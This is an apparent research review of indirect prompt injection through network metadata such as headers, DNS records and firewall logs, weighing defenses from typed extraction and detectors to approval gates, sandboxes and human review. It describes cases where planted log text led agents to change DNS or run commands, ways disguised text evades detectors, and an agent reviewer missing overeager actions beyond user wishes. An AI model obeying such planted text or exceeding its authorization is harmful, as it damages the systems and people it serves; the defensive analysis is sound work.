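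The type of action may also matter. LogJack's planted commands included running unknown code and granting broad access, which models have good reason to treat as suspicious. Correcting a DNS record is ordinary work for an agent connected to Cloudflare. Shah's published list of dangerous commands doesn't include DNS changes, so LogJack provides little evidence about how Sonnet would respond to one.

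How worrying the GhostJacking result is depends partly on details that the press accounts leave unclear. They differ on whether the user asked the agent only to review the blocked events or also to fix errors. A request to fix errors would make the result less surprising, given the effect of LogJack's report-only instruction. The accounts also don't state whether Claude Code asked for approval before it changed the DNS, or whether someone had turned approval requests off. An agent that is asked only for a review and changes a company's DNS without approval is much more dangerous than one whose user approved the change without reading it.

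Swapping the texts between the tests would show which differences matter. If Tenet's text also worked on Sonnet in LogJack's test program, the wording would explain most of the gap. If Shah's 32 texts began to work when Claude Code read them in a Cloudflare log, the cause would be the agent and its tools.

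## Does it help to drop, mark or filter the text before the model reads it?

Dropping a field is the most dependable of these defenses, because a model can't follow instructions or rely on false claims in text it never receives. Converting a field to a date, a number or a fixed choice also removes planted instructions, although the value can still be false. Marking and filtering are less reliable, and their results vary widely between models and kinds of text.

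### Leaving fields out

A fetch tool doesn't have to pass on everything a server sends. An uptime check like the one in Andrews's tests needs only the status code, a three-digit number that shows whether a request succeeded, so its tool could leave out the headers. Andrews advises developers to start with what the fetch tool passes along.

trackr.live recommends withholding headers by default and passing on only what the agent needs, such as the status code, the content type and the final web address. This would have kept all 7,887 of the header injections in Khodayari's data away from the model. That figure follows from the design and is not an experimental result. The final address also remains a weak point, because the site's operator writes it and it has room for a sentence. If the task requires only the host name, the software can cut off the rest.

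Some agents already have this protection. Four commercial fetch services (Firecrawl, Tavily, Exa and Jina Reader) return page contents and don't mention passing on arbitrary headers, according to trackr.live's reading of their documentation. None of them promises to withhold headers as a security measure, so a customer would have to test whether headers get through and watch for changes.

Registration and log tools could apply the same rule. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, point out that tools often return more than the agent needs. An agent that wants one email address may also receive a phone number, a street address and comments. A log tool can report how many requests a firewall blocked overnight without including any User-Agent strings.

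Dropping fields fails when the task depends on them. An agent can't diagnose a faulty header without seeing it, and an analyst may need the exact User-Agent to identify an attacker's software. Dropping fields also fails if the agent can get the same text another way. For example, when Claude Code switches from its web fetcher to curl, it could see headers that the fetcher had withheld.

### Typed extraction

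When an agent needs some of the information in a field, software can return a value of a fixed type instead of the raw text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) does this with two agents. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text and passes the typed value to a privileged agent. Only the privileged agent chooses the system's actions, and it never sees the text.

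The report can contain only numbers, yes/no values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. The software also limits how many values the report can contain, because a long series of numbers could encode a message. The researchers tested the design on three tasks.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, without and with the defense | Successful attacks, without and with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
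| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% and 22.4% | 31.7% and 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% and 91.0% | 63.0% and 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% and 45.0% | 98.9% and 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a score from 0 to 10 cannot contain an instruction. How well the agent still performs depends on how much of the useful meaning fits into the permitted types. The shopping agent could manage with two scores for each product review, one for how favorable it was and one for how relevant. The bug-fixing agent received mainly categories, file numbers and line numbers instead of the written description of the fault.

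Yu and colleagues use a looser method. Before each tool call, a language model specifies what data the reply should contain, in what format and within what limits. It then extracts only that data from the reply. A second step checks whether the reply prompts the model to call another tool and, if so, removes the text responsible.

The test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks. The strongest attack succeeded in 22% to 30% of cases without a defense, depending on the model, and in at most 0.5% with both steps. But Qwen3 32B completed only 45.4% of tasks with the defense on, compared with 83.5% when there was neither an attack nor a defense. The method also lacks the guarantee that fixed types provide, because the extracting model reads the hostile text and can return words.

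False values can get past both methods. Yu and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks up a doctor's email address to send a payment and finds the attacker's address instead. The address has the right format, and the agent never calls a forbidden tool. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could mislead the quarantined agent into reporting false information.

### A domain record with typed fields

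Neither team tested domain records, but many of their fields are easy to convert. Suppose the agent is again looking up the domain behind an odd email. Ordinary software can convert the first six fields below without a language model.

| Field | What the agent receives | What the domain's holder can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Registration date | The domain's age in days | Buy an old domain |
| Risk score | A whole number from 0 to 100 | Try to keep the score low |
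| Country | A two-letter code from a fixed list | Give a false country |
| Name servers | A known company from a list, or "other" | Choose a reputable company |
| TLS certificate | Its type, and whether it is valid today | Get a valid certificate for the domain |
| Email policy in a TXT record | One of a few standard policies, or "none" | Publish a strict policy |
| Organization | Free text | Write any name, claim or instruction |
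| Website title | Free text | Write any title, claim or instruction |

The converted fields can't carry instructions to the agent. If someone writes a sentence in the country field, the sentence fails the check and the agent learns only that the entry is invalid, which is itself useful evidence. These fields can still contribute to a wrong verdict, because a criminal can buy an old domain and give a respectable address.

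The organization's name stays free text because no list contains every possible company. Checking its length or characters would not solve the problem, since a short false claim can look exactly like a name. The developer has several ways to avoid showing it to the agent:

- Software compares the name with a list of companies the user deals with and returns yes or no. This helps to spot an impostor but reveals nothing about an unfamiliar company.
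- A quarantined model sorts the name into a category, such as "company", "person" or "not a name". Planted text could cause a wrong choice but could not add a category.
- Software stores the name in what Jacob and colleagues call an opaque variable. The user can read it, but the privileged agent can't.

An agent could also use an opaque variable to search for other domains with the same registrant. It would request the search, and ordinary software would fill in the registrant's name. But if the agent has to judge whether the name is plausible, some model must read it.

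### Marking text with its source

Provenance marking leaves untrusted text in the context window and labels it as such. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, described three forms, each of which comes with a warning to the model not to obey the marked text:

- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text.
- Datamarking replaces every space in the text with a special character, so that the mark runs all the way through.
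- Encoding converts the whole text into a code that a capable model can read.

Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested these methods on 1,000 artificial documents, each containing an instruction to abandon the task and reply with one keyword. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiters cut the attack success rate from about 60% to about 30%. Datamarking reduced it to about 3% in a summarization test, and encoding reduced it to zero, but encoding also made the model worse at its ordinary tasks. The team advised against delimiters because more effective methods were also easy to add. They also warned that an attacker who learned which symbols were used could insert their own delimiters.

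These models are more than three years old, and the attack was very simple. Datamarking is also hard to apply to technical fields such as host names, which contain no spaces for it to replace.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a form of marking that could work on domain names. Google inserted a mark after every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. Its experiments indicated that this worked mainly by breaking the planted words into unfamiliar tokens. The benefit therefore depended less on the model understanding where the text came from than the name "provenance marking" suggests. Frequent marks could also make it harder for a model to copy a domain name exactly, as an investigator needs it to.

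Delimiters did poorly when the planted text resembled the document around it. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) tested delimiters on artificial financial, legal and general documents. Each figure below is the attack success rate in 90 trials.

| Defense | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
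| Delimiters and a warning | 6.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Task repeated after the document | 8.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Document paraphrased first | 4.4% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

Attacks on Claude Haiku succeeded 13 times without delimiters and 6 times with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Delimiters had no clear effect on the other two models. Blunt commands never worked on Haiku, even without a defense.

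Paraphrasing worked best. A separate model rewrote each document in neutral language, which removed much of the authoritative phrasing the attacks relied on. This is less suitable for network metadata, because a version number or host name may be useless once rewritten. A faithful paraphrase would also preserve any false claim in the original.

Results on operational text are mixed. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested spotlighting on tickets, alerts and logs and found that it cut unsafe actions from 82.5% to 18.3%. But in the experiment by Chiba and colleagues, labeling the parts of a domain name made some models easier to mislead.

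### Training models to rank instructions

Marks work better if a model has learned what to do with them. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of instruction sources that usually places the system prompt above the user and the user above tool output. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) reports that Wallace and colleagues trained a model on invented conflicts between higher and lower sources, and that the model became better at following the higher one.

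Researchers have since tried other ways to teach models the ranking. One method adds information about where each piece of text came from to the model's internal representation of that text. *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides a training dataset intended for frontier models.

The benefit for agents is hard to measure. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that IHEval, a 2025 test that includes tool output, uses tool calls and replies written in advance. IHEval therefore tests how a model handles conflicting instructions in the text it is given, but not what happens when an agent chooses its own tools.

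*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition that came closer to real use, with 464 participants making more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and met a test for concealment. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and the model's family and training mattered more than its general ability. This suggests that training helps, but the results don't separate the effect of instruction ranking from that of other training. Participants could also see the whole conversation, which someone who plants text in a DNS record normally can't.

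Ranking settles conflicts between instructions, so it offers little help when there is no conflict. Claude models usually obeyed Andrews's test headers once the user had told them to follow the site's directions. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a larger test, where attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and left the agent to do whatever the content called for. Ranking also offers little help against a false organization name, which is a claim about who owns a domain and conflicts with no instruction.

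### Classifiers that scan for injection

A detector reads the text before the main model does and estimates whether it contains an attack. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) divides detectors into two main types. Rule-based detectors search for known phrases, so they are fast and precise but miss new wording. Trained detectors learn from examples and recognize more variations, but often flag harmless questions about prompt injection.

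Recent tests show how hard it is to catch most attacks without flagging a great deal of harmless text.

| Test | Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Benchmarks Lie*, mixed prompts | ProtectAI | 8% of indirect injections | 4.2% |
| *When Benchmarks Lie*, mixed prompts | Deepset | 99.8% | 82.4% |
| *LongPIBench*, emails | Prompt Guard | 2% | 1% |
| *LongPIBench*, emails | Prompt Guard 2 | 100% | 95% |
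| *LongPIBench*, paper reviews | PIShield | 66% | 0% |
| *From Detection to Decision*, mixed benchmarks | Range for all detectors | 0.9% to 12.5% | 1% |

In *LongPIBench* (2026), four of the nine detectors flagged either everything or nothing on all three kinds of document. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) concludes that none of the detectors it tested could block text automatically at a low false-alarm rate. Using a general language model as the detector doesn't remove the trade-off between catching injections and raising false alarms. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), changing only the wording of such a detector's prompt raised its detection rate from 11% to 93% and its false-alarm rate from 1.4% to 18.9%.

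Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. Khodayari's survey found about one affected page in 124,000. On pages like those, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag roughly 1,240 harmless pages for each affected page it scanned. If it caught 12.5% of attacks, it would raise about 9,900 false alarms for each one it caught. An agent that investigates suspicious domains would probably see more attacks, so it would raise fewer false alarms per attack caught.

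False alarms can also stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks. When Yu and colleagues put ProtectAI's detector in front of Qwen3 32B, the share of tasks the model completed with no attack present fell from 83.5% to 37.1%.

### Why ordinary-looking text gets through

A detector learns whatever separates the attacks in its training examples from the harmless text. If those attacks mostly tell the model to abandon its instructions, the detector learns to recognize that kind of language. A repair note planted in an error log doesn't use that language, so the detector treats it as harmless.

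*Blind Spots in the Guard* (Pai, 2026) measured this effect by giving language models a few labeled examples and asking them to detect injections in professional documents. When the planted text imitated the document's vocabulary, detection fell from 93.8% to 9.7% with Llama 3.1 8B and from 100% to 55.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Llama's stated confidence was high in 118 of the 122 cases it missed, so sending only the uncertain cases to a person would have caught few of them.

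Adding three examples of disguised attacks raised Gemini's detection of them to 90.4%, but Llama's only to 19.4%. The right examples can therefore help a capable detector, at least against similar attacks. Pai also reports that Llama Guard 3 caught none of the disguised texts. *PARSE* (2026) cautions that Llama Guard 3 is designed to detect harmful content, such as violence, not injections. The Llama Guard 3 test also used stand-in texts because the originals were missing from the records.

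The filters that Shah tested had the same weakness with planted text in logs.

In security work, a detector can also mistake genuine attack commands in logs and scan results for prompt injection. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that retraining on harmless examples reduced false alarms for similar text, but that most false alarms for security-related text from other sources remained.

### Which defenses have faced network metadata?

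Most of these defenses have little or no direct evidence for network metadata.

| Defense | Tests on network metadata | Tests on other material |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving fields out | None, but the result follows from the design if no other route exists | None |
| Typed extraction | None | Reviews, emails, bug reports and simulated office tasks |
| Provenance marking | Log fields such as User-Agent and DNS queries (Pandey and Bhujang), and parts of domain names (Chiba and colleagues) | Documents, emails, web pages, tickets and alerts |
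| Instruction ranking | No separate test; Andrews tested headers on finished models | Conversations and prepared tool output |
| Classifiers and filters | A keyword filter on the same log fields (Pandey and Bhujang) | Prompts, emails, résumés, paper reviews and cloud logs |

The log-field tests used only one small model from 2024. The argument for using any of these defenses on RDAP replies and certificate fields relies on the similarity between that data and other text.

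### Do imperfect layers still help?

Attackers who adapt their text to a particular defense have defeated many published defenses, including 12 that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). But a defense can be worth having even if a determined attacker can get past it. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors a useful but limited layer, because they are easy to install and they stop some unsophisticated attacks. Most of the planted text that surveys have found in headers is unsophisticated. Having to write convincing text and test it against several defenses is also more work for an attacker than copying a well-known phrase.

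Adding layers helps less if they share a weakness. Two defenses that each let through 20% of attacks would together let through 4% if their failures were independent, but 20% if the same texts defeated both. Plausible operational text is likely to defeat both, because its plausibility can get it past a filter and then persuade the model. Ma and colleagues found that some defenses held up against adaptive attacks, especially those that restrict what an agent can do and don't depend on recognizing the hostile text.

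## What is prevented by limiting what the agent may do?

Limits on an agent's actions can prevent leaks, unauthorized changes and code execution even after planted text has misled the model. They do little to prevent wrong verdicts, because a model can give a false answer without calling any tool. In a test on simulated network operations, software that checked each proposed change against a separate approval record let no unsafe action through and still allowed every approved change. That result assumes the attacker can't alter the record.

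### Checking a call against an approval record

An action gate is software between the model and its tools. When the model proposes a tool call, the gate allows it only if a record shows that someone with the right authority has approved the action. Text the agent reads can't change that record, so the gate doesn't need to recognize hostile text.

Suppose an attacker writes into a firewall log that the network team has approved a new address for the company's website. The model may accept this and propose the DNS change. The gate checks the company's change-management system, finds no such approval and refuses the change. More persuasive wording wouldn't help the attacker, because the gate never reads the log.

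Shayoni and colleagues built a gate like this for NetInjectBench, their July 2026 benchmark of agents that run computer networks. It allows a configuration change only if the record shows an active approval, an open maintenance window and a change request number. The tool, the device and the exact change must also match the record. If any check fails, the software discards the proposal and runs a low-risk step instead, with fetching logs as its first choice. (The paper calls the approval record "trusted metadata", but it is unrelated to the network metadata that attackers can write.)

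The test of these rules used ten approved changes, first with correct records and then with records that had one or two details wrong, such as the device or the maintenance window. The gate allowed all ten valid changes and refused all 90 mismatched ones. The test didn't include a model or an attacker, so it shows only that the code follows its rules.

### The NetInjectBench results

The full benchmark has 130 scenarios. Each gives the agent a task from a network operator and a piece of operational text, such as a ticket, a firewall log or a chat message. The text is harmless in 40 scenarios, contains a blunt order in 40, and contains a plausible false claim in another 40, such as an invented approval or an emergency notice from a vendor. The remaining ten involve genuine approved changes.

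The agent chooses one of six simulated tools. Four read logs, performance data, written procedures or a map of the internal network. Of the other two, one opens an incident ticket and one changes a configuration. Three small models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) each ran the 80 attack scenarios, for a total of 240 attack runs per defense.

| Defense | Unsafe actions after blunt orders | Unsafe actions after plausible claims | Unsafe actions, all attacks | Approved changes carried out |
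|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 30 of 30 |
| Warning in the prompt | 13.4% | 37.8% | 25.6% | 30 of 30 |
| Warning repeated after the text | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7% | Not tested |
| Spotlighting with delimiters | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% | Not tested |
| Second model call as judge | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Fixed allowlist | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Approval gate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30 of 30 |

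The judge was a second call to the same model, which received the operator's task and the proposed action but not the planted text or the approval record. Hiding the planted text helped, but the judge still could not check whether anyone had approved the change. For the same reason, it might also reject genuine changes, but the researchers didn't test this.

The averages also hide large differences between models. With spotlighting, Qwen still took unsafe actions in 48.8% of attack runs, compared with 1.3% for Llama. With the judge, the rates were 28.8% for Qwen and 0% for Llama. A company that found a prompt-based defense effective on one model would have to test it again before switching to another. With the gate, the rate was 0% for all three models because the gate's decision didn't depend on how well the model judged the text.

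The fixed allowlist blocked the configuration tool in every case, including all 30 runs with a genuine approval. This overblocking would make the agent useless for that part of its job. The allowlist also did not stop 12 attacks that asked for the map of the internal network, because the tool that reads the map was still on the list. Blocking only the tools that make changes therefore leaves leaks possible. The gate stopped those 12 attacks as well, although the paper describes the gate's checks only for configuration changes.

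Shayoni and colleagues report that the agent's final action was useful in 99.2% of attack runs with the gate. In 82.5% of those runs, the gate rejected the model's proposal and substituted a step such as fetching logs. The benchmark usually counts such steps as useful, so the 99.2% figure doesn't show how often the agent solved the operator's problem.

### How much does 0 of 240 establish?

Zero failures in 240 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.6%. The researchers used the Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a percentage. When there are no failures, its upper limit simplifies to:

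Upper limit = z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / (240 + 3.84) ≈ 1.6%

Here, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence. If a gate failed in 1.6% of independent runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 240 runs would be about 2% (0.984^240 ≈ 0.02).

All three models faced the same 80 scenarios, so the runs weren't fully independent. Counting each scenario once raises the limit to about 4.6%. The main uncertainty, which neither limit captures, is how the gate would perform on real networks. No attack scenario came with a valid approval for the harmful change, so a correctly written gate was bound to refuse it. More scenarios of the same kind would lower the limit but show little more about real networks.

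A gate that checks the agent's changes against approval records will allow the wrong change if a record is out of date or an attacker can edit it. An agent that can approve change requests as well as carry them out could be misled into writing its own approval, so the agent's account should have no write access to approvals.

The benchmark also stops after one tool call. In a longer task, a harmless lookup can bring in planted text that affects a later step. The gate's fallback of fetching logs could do the same, because outsiders may have written some of the text in them. The gate would still check any later configuration change, but the agent could make other mistakes before then.

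The models were small and the scenarios artificial. A current frontier model would probably propose fewer unsafe changes, which would narrow the gap between the gate and the other defenses.

### Labels that restrict later actions

An approval record suits planned changes that somebody has already reviewed, but it is less practical for everyday actions such as sending a report. For these, software can use origin-based enforcement, which checks where the values in a proposed call came from. Each piece of data carries a label recording its source, and the label restricts how the agent can use the data later.

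Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, an early design of this kind, in 2025. *CaMeLoT*, a 2026 paper that extends the design, describes how CaMeL works. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. Separate software runs the program and calls the tools. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text, and the software stores each value with a label that records its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks the values and their labels against a policy, then allows or denies the call.

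These labels help when typed extraction lets through a false value of the right type. If the quarantined model returns an attacker's email address, the label marks it as coming from untrusted text, so the policy can block private data from being sent there.

The cost is that many legitimate tasks depend on values from outside. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, describe an August 2026 design that tries to allow more of these tasks:

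1. Before anyone uses the agent, the developer lists every tool that changes something or sends data out. The developer marks the inputs that could cause harm, such as a payee or a web address, and gives each one a default rule.
2. When a request arrives, a language model called the router reads the request and trusted facts about the user's account, but no outside text. It decides which sources may supply each marked input. If the user asks for a reply to Alice, for example, the address may come from an authenticated email that Alice sent.
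3. As the agent works, ordinary software labels each part of the tool output with its origin. It relies on the platform's own information about who wrote the text and ignores anything the text claims.
4. Before a call that changes something or sends data, ordinary software compares the marked inputs with the rules. Where a rule requires a trusted source, the value must appear there in full. A trusted mention of my-example.com, for instance, doesn't permit a call to example.com.

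Under these rules, a valid signature gives content authority over the agent only if the user also chose the source. A signed advertisement therefore gains no more authority than a signed DNS record.

The design could also suit a firewall log, where the firewall records the visitor's IP address but the visitor supplies the User-Agent. If the user asked an agent to block the addresses behind an attack, the software could accept an address from the IP address field and reject one that appeared only in the User-Agent. Ma and colleagues didn't test logs or other network metadata.

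### What ROPE gained and lost

The main test of ROPE used AgentDyn, a set of 60 simulated tasks in software development, shopping and daily life, many of which require the agent to change its plan along the way. Pairing these tasks with attacks produced 560 cases for each of four models. With ROPE, 0.2% to 0.3% of attacks succeeded. On the model where ROPE did best, the agent completed 84% as many tasks as without a defense.

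The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, including simplified versions of ROPE that replace the router's decisions with fixed rules.

| Defense | Tasks completed with no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| ROPE with default rules only | 25.0% | 0% |
| Every value must come from the request | 18.3% | 0% |
| Any value found during the task is acceptable | 35.0% | 30.6% |
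| DRIFT, which checks actions against a predicted plan | 18.3% | 3.2% |

CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks, probably because its planner has to write the program before it knows what the agent will find. AgentDyn is a hard test for this design, so the result doesn't mean that CaMeL fails on tasks whose steps are clear from the start.

Rewording the attacks made almost no difference to ROPE, because better wording can change what the agent tries to do but not where a value came from. The researchers used AutoDojo, an attack tool that several of them had built, to revise the planted text repeatedly against each defense. On Qwen3 235B, the revisions raised the attack's success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5%.

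The router is a possible weak point. When the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash replaced Claude Opus 4.8 as the router, it relaxed too many rules, and 5.8% of attacks succeeded as a result. When routers could not relax any default rule, no attack succeeded with any router, but the agent completed at most 18.3% of tasks with the cheaper ones.

Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker can write never reaches an input that requires a trusted source. The proof assumes that the labels are accurate, the list of dangerous inputs is complete and the trusted records remain uncontaminated. An attacker may still be able to steer the agent to the wrong permitted value.

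In the tests with fixed attack wording, 51 attacks succeeded against ROPE across two benchmarks and all the models. In 23 of these, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for a hotel promoted in the planted text. Another 21 delivered harmful content, such as a phishing link, to a recipient or destination that the rules permitted. In the other seven, the user had let outside text determine a sensitive value.

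ROPE also blocks legitimate work. In one task, the user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, but the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE blocked the payment because an attacker could have written that number. An agent asked to notify the contact listed in a domain's registration record would probably have the same problem. The user could confirm the address, but that would mean another approval request.

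### What a sandbox contains

A sandbox restricts what a program can reach on a computer, whatever led the agent to run it. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for Claude Code's sandbox, describes three kinds of restriction:

- **Files.** Commands can write only to the current project folder unless the user permits other locations. By default, they can read most of the computer.
- **Processes.** The same restrictions apply to every program that a command starts.
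- **Outgoing connections.** Traffic passes through software outside the sandbox, which permits only approved domains.

The restrictions on files and connections depend on each other. Without limits on connections, an attacker's program could send out any password file it can read. Without limits on files, it could alter system files to gain network access.

A sandbox that allowed connections only to an approved list of servers would have reduced the damage in Hall and Engelbrecht's attack, in which a DNS record supplied a command that the model never read. The command could still have run, but an attacker whose server wasn't on the list shouldn't have been able to take remote control.

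Keeping secrets outside the sandbox adds stronger protection. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's point that nobody can steal a credential from a sandbox that never contained it. This holds whether the threat comes from an attacker, a careless user or the model itself. Strix, the penetration-testing agent, had this protection because it kept its key out of reach of its attack tools.

A sandbox may not cover everything an agent does. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. A separate permission system governs the built-in tools for editing files and the connectors to outside services. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, although an administrator can change this.

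Data can also leak through approved destinations. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out, and that the filter doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Some products sold as isolated have also left DNS lookups open. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its own designs because of failures on permitted outbound connections.

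A sandbox can't detect when an agent misuses an account it has permission to use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that can send email. Planted text could lead the agent to put private data in an ordinary-looking message, which the sandbox would let through. In the GhostJacking attack, the agent changed the DNS settings through an authorized connection to Cloudflare. A sandbox around its shell commands would not have stopped that change, nor would it stop a model from reporting that a malicious domain is safe.

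### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. An agent that summarizes firewall logs needs to read them, but it doesn't need permission to edit DNS records. If its account lacks that permission, planted text can't make the agent edit those records.

SecurityWeek quotes Tenet as saying the danger behind GhostJacking arises wherever one AI can both read outside data and act on it. Tenet expects the same problem in other common combinations, such as a log search tool connected to a software build system. IANS adviser Jeff Brown includes abuse mailboxes, fraud alerts and support tickets among the sources outsiders can write to, so the advice applies well beyond firewall logs.

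Using one agent to read and another to act isn't enough if the reading agent passes free text to the acting agent, as in Tenet's Sentry attack. The separation is much stronger if the reading agent can return only fixed categories and numbers, or if the acting agent's actions need an approval record.

Developers can also narrow the access an agent does need. A DNS agent could have a credential that covers one domain, expires after an hour and can't change mail records. An attacker could then cause less damage, but could still misuse whatever the credential permits. Least privilege therefore gives the least protection when an agent's job is to make important changes, and those agents benefit most from a gate.

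### Human approval and approval fatigue

A person who reviews each action before the agent takes it can also block it. Unlike approval of a lookup, this review happens after the agent has read the planted text, so the reviewer sees what the agent now proposes to do. However, people stop paying attention when they receive too many requests.

A study Anthropic published in August 2026 measured how often people refuse dangerous permission requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

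The testers weren't working on their own systems, so they had less to lose than a network administrator would. Anthropic also published the study to support auto mode, its automated alternative. But the results fit Anthropic's data on ordinary use, in which people approve 97% of permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, however, which suggests they look more closely at occasional, larger decisions. For a DNS change, one request that shows the old and new values would probably get more attention than a separate request for every command.

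In auto mode, a model reviews the agent's proposed calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this reviewer sees those calls and the user's messages, but not the tool output. Text planted in a log therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, so an attacker has to mislead the agent into proposing an action that looks acceptable on its own.

In an early test, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The actions were also mistakes by an overeager agent, not the result of prompt injections. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For planned changes, an approval record would settle whether the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review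 high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Tenet's agent-jackstop

According to SC Media, agent-jackstop, Tenet's free tool for Cursor and Claude Code, denies outgoing network access by default, requires human approval for any command, and prevents programs started by the agent from reading credentials. It also instructs the agent to treat tool output as untrusted.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Tenet advises that blocking outgoing access is alone enough to stop an attacker's download and a data leak. This is consistent with the Datadog and Sentry attacks, in which the agent ran an outside software package. The advice holds only if the attacker cannot use an approved destination.

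The tool's value against the Cloudflare attack is less clear, because the harmful change went through a connector that the company had approved. The approval requirement would help if it covers connector calls as well as shell commands, but this is unclear from the press accounts. Asking for approval of every command also risks the fatigue that Anthropic measured. The instruction to distrust tool output is the weakest of the four controls, since a similar warning failed to stop Tenet's own attack through Sentry. Neither article reports a test of agent-jackstop.

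### Matching the controls to the outcomes

The four possible outcomes of an attack call for different controls. NetInjectBench and ROPE provide experimental evidence for parts of the first two rows of the table below. The other entries mostly follow from how each control works.

| Control | Wrong verdict | Leak | Unauthorized change | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate with an approval record | No | Only if it covers sensitive reads and outgoing messages | Yes, if the record is accurate | Only if it covers commands |
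| Origin-based rules | No | Block recipients that the attacker supplied | Block values that the attacker supplied | Only if a rule covers the command |
| Sandbox | No | Blocks unapproved destinations | Protects files outside the project, but not online accounts | Limits the damage |
| Least privilege | No | Yes, if the agent has no private data or no way to send it | Yes, if the agent has no write access | Yes, if the agent can't run commands |
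| Human approval | Only if the person checks the evidence | If the person notices | If the person notices | If the person notices |
| agent-jackstop | No | Blocks unapproved destinations and some access to credentials | Unclear for connectors | Requires approval and blocks downloads by default |

An agent that manages DNS should have a gate, because changing records is part of its job and a sandbox won't protect the company's account. A penetration-testing agent needs a sandbox more, since it has to run many commands that nobody can list in advance. A log summarizer needs neither write access nor a command line.

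These limits can restrict what happens because of a verdict, but they don't make the verdict more accurate. A company can require separate evidence before the software takes an action such as closing a security alert or adding a domain to a list of safe sites. For a suspicious domain, that evidence could be a reputation score or a match with a list of known company domains. This requirement doesn't help when the agent only writes a report, because the person who reads it then decides what to do.
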